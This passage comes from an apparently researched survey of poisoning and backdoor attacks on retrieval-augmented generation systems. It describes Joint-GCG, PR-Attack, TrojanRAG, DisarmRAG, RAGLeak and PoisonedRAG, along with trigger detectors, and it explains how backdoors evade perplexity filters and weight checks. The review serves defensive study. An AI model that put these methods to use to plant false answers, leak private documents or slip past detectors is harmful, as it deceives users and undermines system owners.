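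At each step, GCG computes a gradient that estimates how the loss would change if the token at a given position were replaced with another. These estimates form a grid, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the model's vocabulary. Joint-GCG needs to add the retriever's grid to the generator's, but their rows and columns don't line up, because the two models split the same text into tokens at different places and have different vocabularies.

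To align the columns, Wang and colleagues use tokens that both vocabularies contain to train a small network to convert the generator's vector for a token into the retriever's vector for the same token. They can then approximate every retriever token as a mixture of generator tokens and convert its gradient to match. This takes about two hours on one graphics card for each pair of models, and the attacker can reuse the result in every later attack on that pair.

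The attacker aligns the rows of the two gradient grids through individual characters. Suppose the retriever splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", with gradients of 4 and 1 for some replacement, while the generator splits it into "unhelp" and "ful". Each character takes the gradient of its retriever token, and each generator token takes the average of its characters. "Unhelp" has two characters with a gradient of 4 and four with a gradient of 1, so it gets 2, and "ful" gets 1. The retriever's gradients now refer to the generator's tokens, so the attacker can add the two grids.

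The sum also needs weights, because an attacker gains little by improving the rank of a passage that is already safely first. The joint loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,I\,L_{\text{gen}}+\alpha L_{\text{ret}}$$

where $L_{\text{ret}}$ is the negative of the cosine similarity between query and passage, and $I$ is 1 if the passage is in the top-k and 0 if it isn't. The weight $\alpha$ depends on the planted passage's lead over the best legitimate one:

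$$\alpha=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m=\frac{s(q,p)-s(q,d_0)}{\bar g}$$

Here $d_0$ is the best legitimate passage and $\bar g$ is the average gap between neighbouring scores in the results. Suppose the average gap is 0.02 and the best legitimate passage scores 0.76. A planted passage scoring 0.80 leads by two gaps, so $\alpha$ is 0.12 and the search concentrates on the generator. If the planted passage scores only 0.74, it trails by one gap, and $\alpha$ rises to 0.73. The formula in Wang and colleagues' extended version has the opposite sign, which would put the most weight on retrieval when the planted passage is furthest ahead.

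The factor $I$ is also odd because it removes the generation loss when the passage drops out of the top-k. That loss is never negative, so dropping out can lower the total. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a similarity of 0.80 and a generation loss of 2, the total is 0.6. If a replacement lowers the similarity to 0.70 and the passage leaves the top-k, the total falls to −0.35, so the search would choose that replacement even though the passage is no longer retrieved. The planted passages reached the top five for 99–100% of questions, so the working code presumably handles this case differently.

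### How much joint optimisation gains

Wang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, with one planted passage per question. Starting from the same passage, they compared Joint-GCG with GCG applied to the generator alone and with LIAR, which alternates short rounds of optimisation for the retriever and the generator and reserves separate tokens for each. Each cell gives the success rate for Llama-3-8B, then Qwen2-7B.

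| Retriever and dataset | Unoptimised passage | Generator only | LIAR | Joint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, MS-MARCO | 51% / 49% | 90% / 91% | 89% / 95% | 94% / 96% |
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 50% / 34% | 72% / 70% | 89% / 86% | 92% / 95% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 59% / 60% | 90% / 97% | 92% / 98% | 97% / 99% |
| BGE, MS-MARCO | 31% / 27% | 68% / 67% | 84% / 92% | 87% / 92% |
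| BGE, Natural Questions | 39% / 31% | 93% / 97% | 89% / 93% | 93% / 98% |
| BGE, HotpotQA | 46% / 46% | 98% / 99% | 94% / 96% | 99% / 99% |

Wang and colleagues report that Joint-GCG beats earlier methods by 5% on average and by up to 25%. The 25% gain is over generator-only optimisation, which does not try to protect retrieval. LIAR is a better baseline for comparing joint with staged optimisation, because it also works on both models. Joint-GCG's gain over LIAR ranges from zero to nine percentage points and averages 3.7. Joint-GCG did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other, so the advantage is probably real, but it is small.

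Joint-GCG's large gains over generator-only optimisation come from better retrieval. On Natural Questions with Contriever, passages optimised only for the generator reached the top five for 72% of questions, and Llama-3 gave the false answer to 72%, so nearly every retrieved passage seems to have worked. Joint-GCG raised retrieval to 99% and attack success to 92%, so a slightly smaller share of retrieved passages worked. Where generator-only passages already reached the top five at least 94% of the time, Joint-GCG added at most seven points to attack success.

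Wang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the alignment of vocabularies and tokens, the search followed only the generator's gradient but still used both losses to choose among candidate replacements. Success fell by an average of 1.1 points across the six Contriever tests, though the paper gives the average loss as 2%. When they instead removed the retrieval loss from that choice, success fell by 3.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking each candidate passage against the retriever, which doesn't require aligned gradients.

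Wang and colleagues compared Joint-GCG directly with the method in *Phantom* on the refusal task, using three trigger words and Llama-3. After 32 steps, Joint-GCG was ahead by eight percentage points on every trigger: 88% to 80% for "amazon", 92% to 84% for "xbox" and 96% to 88% for "iphone". But they ran this test only once, on 25 queries per trigger, so each eight-point lead is a difference of two queries. Both methods also started at 76–88%, before any optimisation for the generator.

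Joint-GCG also requires the attacker to have copies of both models and see which passages the system retrieves for the target question. When Wang and colleagues replaced the real retrieved passages with invented ones during optimisation, success on MS-MARCO with Contriever and Llama-3 fell from 94% to 62%, compared with 51% for the unoptimised passage. In all four combinations of retriever and generator, optimising against invented passages raised success by only 9–11 percentage points over not optimising.

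Passages optimised for one generator also lost most of their advantage on another. With BGE as the retriever on MS-MARCO, passages optimised for Llama-3 succeeded 41% of the time on Qwen2. Passages optimised for Qwen2 succeeded 92% of the time, and unoptimised ones 27%. On GPT-4o, optimisation raised the success rate by two percentage points.

Transfer rates between retrievers were much higher, but optimisation improved them in only one direction. Passages optimised for Contriever reached BGE's top five 87% of the time, compared with 70% for unoptimised passages. Passages optimised for BGE reached Contriever's top five 96% of the time, compared with 98% for unoptimised ones.

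### A backdoor in the prompt

If the attacker can also alter what the generator receives along with the passages, the attack does not have to rely on the planted passage alone. PR-Attack puts a backdoor in the prompt and plants one 20-token text for each target question. The prompt includes a soft prompt, a set of trainable vectors that has no readable text and that the model processes alongside the vectors of ordinary words. Jiao and colleagues use 15 such vectors, and their trigger is a fixed rare word.

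In simplified notation, the attacker chooses the soft prompt $\theta$ and the planted texts $p_1,\dots,p_M$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[-\log P(y_i^*\mid q_i,C_i,t,\theta)-\log P(y_i\mid q_i,C_i,\theta)-\lambda\,s(q_i,p_i)\Big]$$

where, for every question $i$,

$$C_i=\text{the top-}k\text{ passages for }q_i\text{ in }\mathcal D\cup\{p_1,\dots,p_M\}$$

The first term rewards the false answer $y_i^*$ when the trigger $t$ is present, and the second rewards the correct answer $y_i$ when the trigger is absent. The third term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps each planted text close to its question.

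Jiao and colleagues call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner level is retrieval, which selects the highest-scoring passages and can be solved exactly by sorting the scores. The outer level optimises the texts and the soft prompt, accounting for the fact that changing a text may change what the retriever returns.

The attack alternates between adjusting the planted texts and training the soft prompt. With the soft prompt fixed, it adjusts the probability of each token in the texts. Because the texts are sampled from those probabilities, ordinary gradients aren't available. The attack instead makes a small random change and uses the effect on the loss to estimate which direction to adjust the probabilities. It then fixes the texts and trains the soft prompt by ordinary gradient descent. Jiao and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee about the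 amount of computation this takes, but it doesn't show that the process finds the best attack.

With Vicuna on Natural Questions, PR-Attack succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 76% for an attack on the prompt alone and 62% for PoisonedRAG, which only adds passages to the corpus. The best competing attack, GGPP, succeeded 79% of the time. It uses a prefix in the prompt to steer the retriever towards a planted passage. Across six generators and three datasets, PR-Attack succeeded 91–100% of the time and beat the best alternative by 7–34 percentage points.

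The comparison is uneven. PoisonedRAG normally plants several passages per question, but here it was limited to one and couldn't change the prompt. GGPP changes both the prompt and the corpus, but it uses the prompt to influence retrieval and relies on the planted passage to steer the generator's answer. The results don't include a baseline soft prompt trained on the same questions and answers with no planted texts. The gain over PoisonedRAG therefore can't be attributed to coordinating the prompt and corpus, since the trained prompt might do nearly as well alone.

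This is a serious possibility because the attack trains the soft prompt on the target questions, and Jiao and colleagues report no results on questions held back from training. For a model the size of Vicuna-7B, 15 vectors contain about 61,000 adjustable numbers, which may be enough to store a lot about a short list of questions, including two answers for each. The results with the trigger off also support this possibility. The table shows figures for Natural Questions.

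| Generator | False answer, trigger on | Correct answer, ordinary RAG | Correct answer, PR-Attack with trigger off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 93% | 83% | 89% |
| Llama-2 7B | 91% | 80% | 84% |
| GPT-J 6B | 99% | 79% | 89% |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | 98% | 83% | 91% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 67% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 99% | 77% | 94% |

Jiao and colleagues report that a system under attack answers more questions correctly than an unattacked one, even though its corpus contains a planted text for each question. They present this as evidence of stealth. But the second term of the objective trains the soft prompt to produce these correct answers, so the improvement could come from the prompt memorising some of them.

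Memorisation is one explanation, but the soft prompt may instead have taught small models to read passages more carefully, or to phrase answers in a way that the string-matching score recognises. Two simple tests would help to separate these possibilities. The first is to plant texts for new questions and use the existing soft prompt. The second is to keep the prompt and the trigger but remove the planted texts. If the models still gave the false answers in the second test, PR-Attack would be a backdoored prompt with little need for retrieval.

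The soft prompt also makes the attack harder to carry out than Jiao and colleagues suggest. Anyone can copy and paste a text prompt from a marketplace, but a soft prompt is a set of vectors trained for one particular model, so the victim would have to run that model and load the attacker's vectors into it. A malicious company that runs the whole service could do this easily, but it could also change the answers in simpler ways.

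### A backdoor in the generator's weights

An attacker who can influence the generator's training doesn't need to plant anything in the corpus. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) poison the data a developer uses to fine-tune a generator for medical questions. Each poisoned example contains documents, a question and a trigger word, and its target output is a copy of the documents. Once the generator is part of a RAG system, the attacker sends a query with the trigger and receives the private documents the retriever found.

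The attacker doesn't know which retriever or corpus the victim uses, but can steer retrieval by choosing the query. A question about a disease retrieves the documents on that disease, and the backdoor reveals them. The retriever works as its owner intended. The attacker is also the user, whereas in *Phantom* and BadRAG the attacker relies on other people to set off the trigger.

With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attack extracted at least one of the three retrieved documents in an average of 82% of tests on Llama-3.1-8B, 97% on Qwen2.5-7B and 94% on Gemma-2B. Llama's rate was 31% on the PubMedQA dataset and above 98% on the other three. Poisoning 3% of the data was almost as effective as 5% on the one dataset where Peng and colleagues varied the amount. They also trained Gemma to paraphrase the documents instead of copying them, which is harder to spot, and this version succeeded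 64% of the time.

Without a backdoor, an attacker can ask the generator to repeat its context, but how often this works varies greatly between models. Three such prompt injections extracted documents from Gemma at most 1% of the time. On Llama, the most effective one worked on 73% of MedQA queries before ordinary fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, perhaps because training a model only to answer medical questions makes it worse at following unrelated requests.

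The backdoor also made Gemma more vulnerable to these ordinary injections, even though they didn't contain the trigger. On one medical dataset, MedMCQA, their success rates rose from 1% or less to between 16% and 19%. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the rise, because a version of Gemma fine-tuned on clean data leaked documents in no more than 0.6% of the same tests. Peng and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples taught the model to repeat its context in general, not only when the trigger was present. Anyone could then exploit part of the backdoor without knowing the trigger, but routine tests for prompt injection would also be more likely to reveal it.

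RAGLeak, a later attack, is designed to make the stolen text less recognisable. Chen and colleagues train the generator to output the retrieved documents in a reversible code, which the attacker decodes with a second language model. The encoded text bears little resemblance to the corpus, so it is harder to detect with a filter that looks for copied passages.

The trigger is part of the query, so the retriever also processes it. A meaningful word could shift the query towards a different subject and change which documents the retriever returns. Chen and colleagues use an emoji partly for this reason. The attacker must therefore design the generator's backdoor to suit the retriever, even without altering the retriever itself.

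Across three generators of about three billion parameters each, RAGLeak succeeded in 91–100% of tests on medical conversations, 58–73% on company emails and 86–88% on computer code. A test counts as a success when the recovered text overlaps sufficiently with the retrieved documents. On code, generators with no backdoor already met this standard 40–44% of the time, presumably by writing code much like the retrieved examples, so the backdoor itself added about 43–46 points.

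RAGLeak also used far more poisoned data than the earlier attack, 40% of the fine-tuning examples by default. An attacker who trains and releases the model can choose any proportion, but someone who can only slip examples into another developer's dataset would find 40% much harder to achieve than 5%.

The attacks by Peng et al. and Chen et al. alter the generator and leave the retriever unchanged. BiasRAG, by Bagwe et al., instead alters the query encoder and plants passages for an unmodified generator. BALD-RAG comes closest to covering the whole pipeline because it combines a fine-tuned generator with planted passages, but it still uses an ordinary retriever. None of these experiments measures what an attacker would gain by putting backdoors in the weights of both the retriever and the generator. The gain may be small when altering one model already succeeds more than 90% of the time, and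 the attacker would have to persuade the victim to adopt both models.

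## What each stage achieves alone and what the second adds

To measure what a joint attack gains, researchers have to test its halves separately. The retriever can be ordinary or backdoored. The corpus can contain nothing from the attacker, false passages only, or false passages and an instruction for the generator not to check them. None of the attack papers discussed so far tests all six combinations on the same questions. Dai and colleagues come closest, testing four. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions, with GPT-4o mini as the generator and a prompt instructing it to check its sources. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

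| Retriever | Nothing planted | False passages only | False passages and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not reported | 39–48% | 83% with an instruction optimised for retrieval; plain wording not tested |
| Backdoored | Not tested | 41–42% | 62–94%, depending on how the attacker changes the retriever |

The missing figure for an ordinary retriever with nothing planted matters little, because an unattacked system would rarely give an arbitrary false answer. A figure for a plainly worded instruction with an ordinary retriever would be more useful. The retriever would probably never return such an instruction, since *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* found that natural queries didn't retrieve malicious text unless an attacker had optimised it. The 83% comes from an instruction that the GASLITE method had made retrievable by adding near-gibberish, apparently with an unedited retriever.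 The best evidence on a backdoored retriever with nothing planted comes from Xu and colleagues, who measured other kinds of harm.

### Planted passages and an ordinary retriever

PoisonedRAG is the usual benchmark for attacks on the corpus alone. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the corpus or query the generator. In the simpler of two versions, the attacker can't query the retriever either.

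Each planted passage has two parts. The first makes the false claim in about 30 words. A language model writes it, and the attacker keeps it if a model given only this text gives the false answer. This took between one and three attempts on average. The second part makes the passage similar to the question so that the retriever selects it. In the simpler version, this part is a copy of the question. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can instead optimise this part.

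Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and tested eight generators, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2. The simpler version of the attack succeeded 88–97% of the time on Natural Questions, 93–99% on HotpotQA and 89–96% on MS-MARCO. Success was measured by string matching, which didn't inflate these rates much. When the researchers read the answers from five of the generators on Natural Questions, they counted 86–98% as successes.

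PoisonedRAG tested the two parts of its planted text, a copy of the question and a false claim, separately on PaLM 2. On Natural Questions, the copied question alone filled all five places for retrieved passages in the prompt but produced the false answer 3% of the time. The false claim alone filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time, and combining the two raised success to 97%. Adding the question to the claim had a similar effect on MS-MARCO, where success rose from 57% to 91%. It added nothing on HotpotQA, because the claim alone already filled nearly every place and always succeeded.

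A simple change in wording can therefore do much of what a retriever backdoor is supposed to do, as Liu and colleagues' comparison with CAREAttack also suggested.

PoisonedRAG does much worse against a generator that checks its sources. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the simpler version of the attack succeeded only 39% of the time on GPT-4o mini, although 96% of the passages retrieved into the prompt were false. Retrieving more false passages could hardly have helped the attack.

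### A backdoored retriever and an untouched corpus

Xu and colleagues tested backdoored retrievers on a corpus that the attacker can't change. The victim is a search agent, a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Each search sends the retriever both the user's original question and the agent's new query, so a trigger in the question stays active throughout. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B and searched Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues trained three kinds of backdoor and tested each on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA.

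The first kind of attack hides useful evidence by training the retriever to pair triggered queries with passages that the original retriever ranked near the bottom. Inserting the trigger then lowered F1, the word-overlap score for answers, by 19–31 points. With the retriever E5 and the trigger "author", for example, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 54 to 26. Without the trigger, scores stayed within two points of the original retriever's.

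Most of the loss must come from the backdoor rather than from inserting the trigger word, because losses were about as large on questions that already contained the word.

The second kind makes the retriever keep returning one existing document to the agent. Xu and colleagues chose a passage about Pavia Cathedral, which is irrelevant to most of the questions. With the trigger, the passage reached the top three in every search round for at least 99.8% of questions, and F1 fell by 22–30 points. Without the trigger, it appeared at all for only 2–3% of questions.

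The third kind makes the agent search for longer. The attacker trains a separate model to recognise passages that tend to come just before an agent stops searching. In the strongest version, the retriever then learns to favour passages that the model rates least likely to end the search. The number of searches rose by 78–88%, the text the agent accumulated by 81–87%, and the time to finish by 80–126%. The F1 score of the answers fell by 24–29 points.

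Some of the extra searching probably comes from a lack of useful evidence. The Pavia Cathedral backdoor wasn't designed to prolong searches, but it lengthened them by 35–59%. The comparison with the tests of prolonged search is rough because those tests used different training and had no fixed limit on rounds.

None of these backdoors can make the system give a particular false answer that the corpus doesn't support. If no passage says that a certain actor played Sauron, changing the ranking can't put that claim in the prompt. The generator has to answer from memory, guess or give up. Memory probably helps explain why answers held up better on TriviaQA (F1 of 47 to 52) than on HotpotQA (25 to 27) when the backdoor hid the evidence. HotpotQA's questions also require evidence from several documents.

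The attacker can still influence which wrong answer appears. Xu and colleagues published five examples from the Pavia Cathedral test in which the agent's wrong answer appears in the promoted passage. In one, the agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci" to a question about the American president's helicopter. They selected these examples, so it is unclear how often this happens.

A backdoored retriever would be more useful to an attacker if the corpus already contained a suitable document. Liu and colleagues include this case in their threat model, giving the example of an online shop that edits its own retriever to promote certain products. An attacker might promote politically slanted articles in the same way. BadRAG planted real but one-sided articles, but an attacker wouldn't need to do so in a news archive that already had them.

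### Backdooring the retriever when the passages are already planted

When Dai and colleagues trained TrojanRAG's retriever to favour the false passages, those passages filled every place in the prompt. The attack succeeded on 41% of questions with a rare-token trigger and 42% with an ordinary phrase. The simpler version of PoisonedRAG had already reached 39% with a retriever that had not been trained this way. The difference of two or three questions in 100 could easily be due to chance.

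TrojanRAG's original experiments don't show how much of its 90% success on Vicuna came from training the retriever. PoisonedRAG reached 88% on Vicuna-7B with an ordinary retriever. Together, these results suggest that training the retriever adds little when the false passages are well written, but the two studies used different retrievers, questions and passages, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

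Cheng and colleagues describe TrojanRAG's backdoor as robust, and the retrieval results support this. The low success rate in Dai and colleagues' test comes from the generator, which was prompted to check its sources. Cheng and colleagues didn't test such a prompt.

Backdooring the retriever helps much more when the planted document has to be retrieved for a whole topic. In Clop and Teglia's tests on nutrition questions, the attack succeeded 15–44% of the time with the ordinary retriever and 71–100% of the time with the backdoored one.

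For questions about Alzheimer's disease, a narrower topic, the gain depended on the size of the collection and the number of documents in the prompt. When Llama-3 received three documents from a collection of more than five million, the backdoor raised the attack's success rate from 46% to 99%. When it received ten documents from the small medical collection, the rate was 95% with or without the backdoor. In that second setting, the attack on Vicuna succeeded slightly less often with the backdoor (17%) than without it (19%).

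The planted documents also differed in these comparisons. The attack on the ordinary retriever used several, while the backdoor used one. The backdoor's instruction was also worded more forcefully, because Clop and Teglia had found this wording effective for a document ranked first. A clean test would have used the same documents in both cases.

### Getting the suppressing instruction to the generator

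A suppressing instruction also has little in common with the question, so an attacker has more reason to backdoor the retriever. Dai and colleagues trained three versions of TrojanRAG's retriever, one to return the false passages, one to return the instruction, and one to return both. They repeated this with a contrastive baseline, which has no separate trigger and ties each target question directly to what it should retrieve. The false passages were in the corpus in every run.

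The next table compares these results with those from DisarmRAG's edited retriever and from HotFlip and GASLITE, which reword the instruction instead of changing the retriever. The average number of false passages comes from the paper's retrieval F1 scores.

| Method | Instruction in top five | False passages in top five | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanRAG, towards false passages | Not used | 5.0 | 41–42% |
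| TrojanRAG, towards both | 0% | 5.0 | 41–42% |
| TrojanRAG, towards the instruction | 100% | 3.4–3.6 | 62–65% |
| Contrastive baseline, towards false passages | Not used | 5.0 | 41% |
| Contrastive baseline, towards the instruction | 72% | 4.3 | 71% |
| Contrastive baseline, towards both | 100% | 4.0 | 85% |
| HotFlip | 34% | Not reported | 54% |
| HotFlip, with a perplexity filter | 7% | Not reported | 41% |
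| GASLITE | 100% | Not reported | 83% |
| GASLITE, with a perplexity filter | 0% | Not reported | 35% |
| DisarmRAG's edited retriever | 100% | 3.9 | 94% |

For HotFlip, GASLITE and the contrastive baseline, the success rate closely follows how often the instruction reaches the generator. A simple rule fits these results well:

$$\text{success} \approx 38\% + 48\% \times (\text{share of questions that retrieve the instruction})$$

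When the instruction arrives for 34% of questions, the rule gives 54%, matching HotFlip's result. At 72% it gives 73%, and the contrastive baseline got 71%. At 100% it gives 86%, compared with measured rates of 83% and 85%. With only 100 questions, some of this agreement must be luck. Still, it suggests that the instruction adds nearly 50 points on GPT-4o mini and that the method of delivery makes little difference. GASLITE's near-gibberish worked almost as well as the contrastive baseline's ordinary prose, although Dai and colleagues argue that language models readily notice and ignore unnatural text.

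A perplexity filter removed GASLITE's instruction and widened DisarmRAG's lead over GASLITE from 11 points to 59. The attacker's gain from modifying the retriever therefore depends largely on whether the victim filters out strange text.

Dai and colleagues don't report a success rate for putting the suppressing instruction and the false claim in the same passage, so it is unclear how much less often an attacker would succeed by doing that and leaving the retriever unmodified.

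### Why training towards both goals failed

When Dai and colleagues trained TrojanRAG's retriever to return both the false passages and the instruction, it never returned the instruction. They explain that the false passages are already about the question's subject, so training can easily bring them closer to the query. The instruction is about something else, so the trigger has to pull the query away from its subject to reach it.

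The number of passages retrieved probably mattered too. The attacker planted five false passages and the retriever returned only five passages, so the instruction could have outranked every legitimate passage and still finished sixth. TrojanRAG's loss doesn't require the instruction to outrank the false passages, because it treats both as correct results. A test with fewer false passages or more retrieved passages would show whether the training failed or the false passages took all the available places.

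Training TrojanRAG towards the instruction alone, rather than towards the false passages as well, raised success by about 20 points because the retriever could find those passages without being trained to. The contrastive baseline could learn both goals at once, perhaps because it linked each question directly to the instruction instead of relying on one trigger for all questions.

TrojanRAG's 62–65% is surprisingly low for a system that retrieved the instruction every time, since the rule above would predict 86%. TrojanRAG retrieved slightly fewer false passages than DisarmRAG, which left room for about half a legitimate passage per question. That seems too little to explain the gap, because in another of Dai and colleagues' tests, DisarmRAG succeeded more than 70% of the time on GPT-4o mini even with at least four legitimate passages in the prompt.

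The order of the passages may have mattered, or the generator may have reacted to the trigger words in the question. The paper doesn't investigate either possibility, so better retrieval may not be the only reason for the gap between TrojanRAG and DisarmRAG.

### How fair the comparison is

Dai and colleagues ran the comparison to show that their own attack was better, and they used one dataset and one generator. They took the false passages from PoisonedRAG instead of building them as Cheng and colleagues did. TrojanRAG was designed to retrieve false answers, so using it to deliver a suppressing instruction falls outside its intended purpose.

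The two attacks also use different kinds of trigger. One copy of TrojanRAG's retriever is meant to respond to its trigger in many questions. DisarmRAG's triggers are the target questions themselves, and it reaches 94% by editing a new copy of the retriever for each question. With 25 target questions in a single copy, it reaches 78%, which is probably a fairer figure to compare with TrojanRAG's 62–65% and roughly halves the gap.

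TrojanRAG's separate trigger might also hide the attack from an auditor, but neither this comparison nor the original experiments show how often the target questions get the false answer without the trigger.

DisarmRAG's clearer advantage is that it disturbs ordinary retrieval less. The table gives the share of correct passages in the top 100 results.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
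|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 71% | 67% |
| TrojanRAG | 80% | 63% | 60% |
| Contrastive baseline | 65% | 50% | 57% |
| DisarmRAG, one target | 76% | 70% | 67% |

TrojanRAG's retriever improved on Natural Questions, its training dataset, and got worse on the other two datasets. The contrastive baseline came within nine points of DisarmRAG's attack success, but it damaged retrieval so badly that even a basic quality check would probably reveal a problem.

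### What each attack requires

These attacks need only modest computing power. Dai and colleagues report that GASLITE takes about three and a half minutes to attack one question, and that earlier methods of poisoning a retriever take about 11 minutes on average. Access is harder to get, and a joint attack usually needs more of it.

Planting passages is the easiest approach when the system collects text from public sources. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, which plants only one passage per question and reportedly still outperforms earlier attacks.

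| Attack | What the attacker writes to | What the victim has to do | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG | Corpus | Include the planted text | Chosen false answer |
| *Backdoor in the Loop* | Retriever weights | Use the attacker's retriever | Worse answers, longer searches |
| Clop and Teglia's backdoor | Fine-tuning data and corpus | Fine-tune on the attacker's data and include the planted document | Inserted link or advertisement |
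| TrojanRAG, DisarmRAG | Retriever weights and corpus | Use the attacker's retriever and include the planted text | Chosen false answer |
| RAGLeak | Generator weights | Use the attacker's generator | Leaked documents |

A backdoored retriever can affect systems whose corpus is closed to the attacker, such as Xu and colleagues' examples of a collection of scientific papers and a company's official technical documentation. Chen and colleagues' RAGLeak doesn't need a planted claim either, because it is designed to steal documents already in the corpus.

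Joint attacks like DisarmRAG need the same victim to install the attacker's retriever and index the attacker's passages. This is most plausible when many systems index the same public source. A retriever published for general use could reach developers the attacker doesn't know, and some of them might index Wikipedia. But the attacker has to choose the target questions before publishing the retriever. Dai and colleagues suggest that the attacker could change the targets later by uploading new versions, which would help only if victims installed the updates and rebuilt their indexes.

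A rough calculation shows how much the gain depends on adoption. Suppose an attacker has already planted false passages for a question in the victim's corpus. With GPT-4o mini and a checking prompt, PoisonedRAG's better version succeeds 48% of the time. If the victim also uses the attacker's retriever, with the instruction in the corpus, success rises to 94%. For a probability $r$ that the victim uses that retriever, the overall rate is

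$$48\%+46\%\times r$$

Average success is 71% if half of the victims install the retriever, but only 48.5% if one in 100 does, in which case the joint attack adds almost nothing on average. But the attack succeeds much more often against the few victims who do install the retriever, and publishing it doesn't weaken the attack on anyone else.

A realistic value of $r$ is hard to estimate. Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker would struggle to tamper with a retriever released by a large company such as Google or Meta. But among third-party modified versions of BGE-M3, Dai and colleagues found a Korean one with more than 85,000 downloads and one for Spanish law with about 76,000. Download counts don't measure how many people used these models in working systems, but these are high enough to suggest that unofficial retrievers can attract a large audience.

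Some coordinated attacks need less access to the retriever. Joint-GCG only has to plant a passage, but it needs copies of both the retriever and the generator, and it gains less than four points on average over optimising the passage for each model in turn. PR-Attack reports larger gains, but the victim has to load a soft prompt from the attacker.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The success rates above come from experiments, mostly on public question sets. *Phantom*'s attack on NVIDIA's Chat with RTX is the test closest to ordinary use, and it showed that a planted document could control an existing product. However, it was a demonstration by researchers and left the retriever unchanged.

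The real-world evidence is better for how a backdoored retriever would reach its victims. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company JFrog about malicious models on Hugging Face, which carried code that could run on the computer of anyone who loaded them. A retriever with a backdoor in its weights needs no such code, so a file format that blocks executable code would not stop it.

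In PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited a language model to spread a false claim and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edit changed the model's accuracy on standard tests by less than 0.1%. PoisonGPT altered a generator instead of a retriever, but it showed that someone could publish a model with a hidden change that routine benchmarks would not detect.

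## Detecting, removing and withstanding joint backdoors

PoisonGPT showed that a model with a backdoor can pass standard benchmarks. A defender can search for the backdoor, try to train it away, or design the rest of the system so that a compromised part does less harm. Most tests of defences on backdoored retrievers come from the papers that introduced the attacks. The researchers had reason to show defences failing and often had to adapt tools designed for image or text classifiers. RAG defences from 2025 and 2026 mostly address corpus poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the retriever unchanged.

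### Comparing the retriever with a trusted one

The simplest check is to run a suspect retriever and a trusted one on the same test sets. This works only if the backdoor disturbs ordinary retrieval. TrojanRAG's backdoor does, and Dai and colleagues point out that its losses on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO would distinguish it from a clean retriever. DisarmRAG's edit for a single question barely changed Contriever's scores, but on another retriever, GTE, it lowered the share of correct Natural Questions passages in the top 100 from 87.0% to 83.4%. A drop of three or four points is weak evidence of a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning can also move scores by this much.

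A defender can also inspect the weights. Earlier research found that backdoors in language models can concentrate a weight matrix's energy in a few of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Dai and colleagues looked for this effect in an edited Contriever, assuming that the defender knows which layers to examine. On average, the largest four, eight and 32 singular values held 9%, 11% and 20% of the energy, the same as in the original Contriever and in a clean version fine-tuned on MS-MARCO.

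This shows only that the singular values of the weights can't reveal the edit. Very different matrices can have the same singular values, and a defender who has the original weights can still see every change by subtracting them from the suspect ones. The difference is hard to interpret, though, because DisarmRAG's edit is low-rank and so are the changes made by LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. The defender would therefore know that somebody had modified the retriever, but not why.

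Comparing the suspect and trusted retrievers' results for each live question might be more informative than comparing their average scores. A suppressing instruction would stand out if only the suspect retriever ranked it highly. False passages about the question would be harder to spot, because a trusted retriever often returns them too. None of the attack studies tested this type of comparison.

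### Searching for triggers

Xu and colleagues adapted seven detectors to retrievers and tested them on backdoors triggered by the word "author". Two of the detectors search for the trigger itself. They look for an artificial prefix $u$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\theta}(x,u)-\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\theta_0}(x,u)\big]$$

where $D$ is one minus the cosine similarity between a question's vector before and after adding the prefix, $\theta$ is the suspect retriever and $\theta_0$ is a clean one. (The full objective also includes a small penalty that keeps the prefix close to ordinary word vectors.) A prefix that moves the suspect retriever's vectors a long way and the clean retriever's only slightly may resemble the trigger. The detector then gives high scores to questions containing similar words.

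The other detectors look for unusual queries. The test used 1,000 unmodified questions from the MuSiQue dataset, 30 of which contained "author". The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random triggered question scores higher than a random untriggered one. Guessing gives 50%, and the table shows how far each detector's AUROC was from 50%, so the maximum is 50 percentage points.

| Detector | What it examines | What the defender needs | Backdoor that hides evidence | Backdoor that promotes one document |
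|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Position along the main direction in which query vectors vary | Query vectors | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Activation Clustering | Membership of the smaller of two clusters of query vectors | Query vectors | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| Trigger search (two versions) | Similarity to a recovered prefix | Gradients and a clean retriever | 38.2 and 40.0 | 25.0 and 26.7 |
| Top-k instability | Change in results after adding a harmless word | Retrieved results | 44.6 | 34.0 |
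| RAP | Change in the query vector after adding a harmless word | Query vectors | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| STRIP | Variety of results after mixing questions together | Retrieved results | 20.6 | 22.3 |

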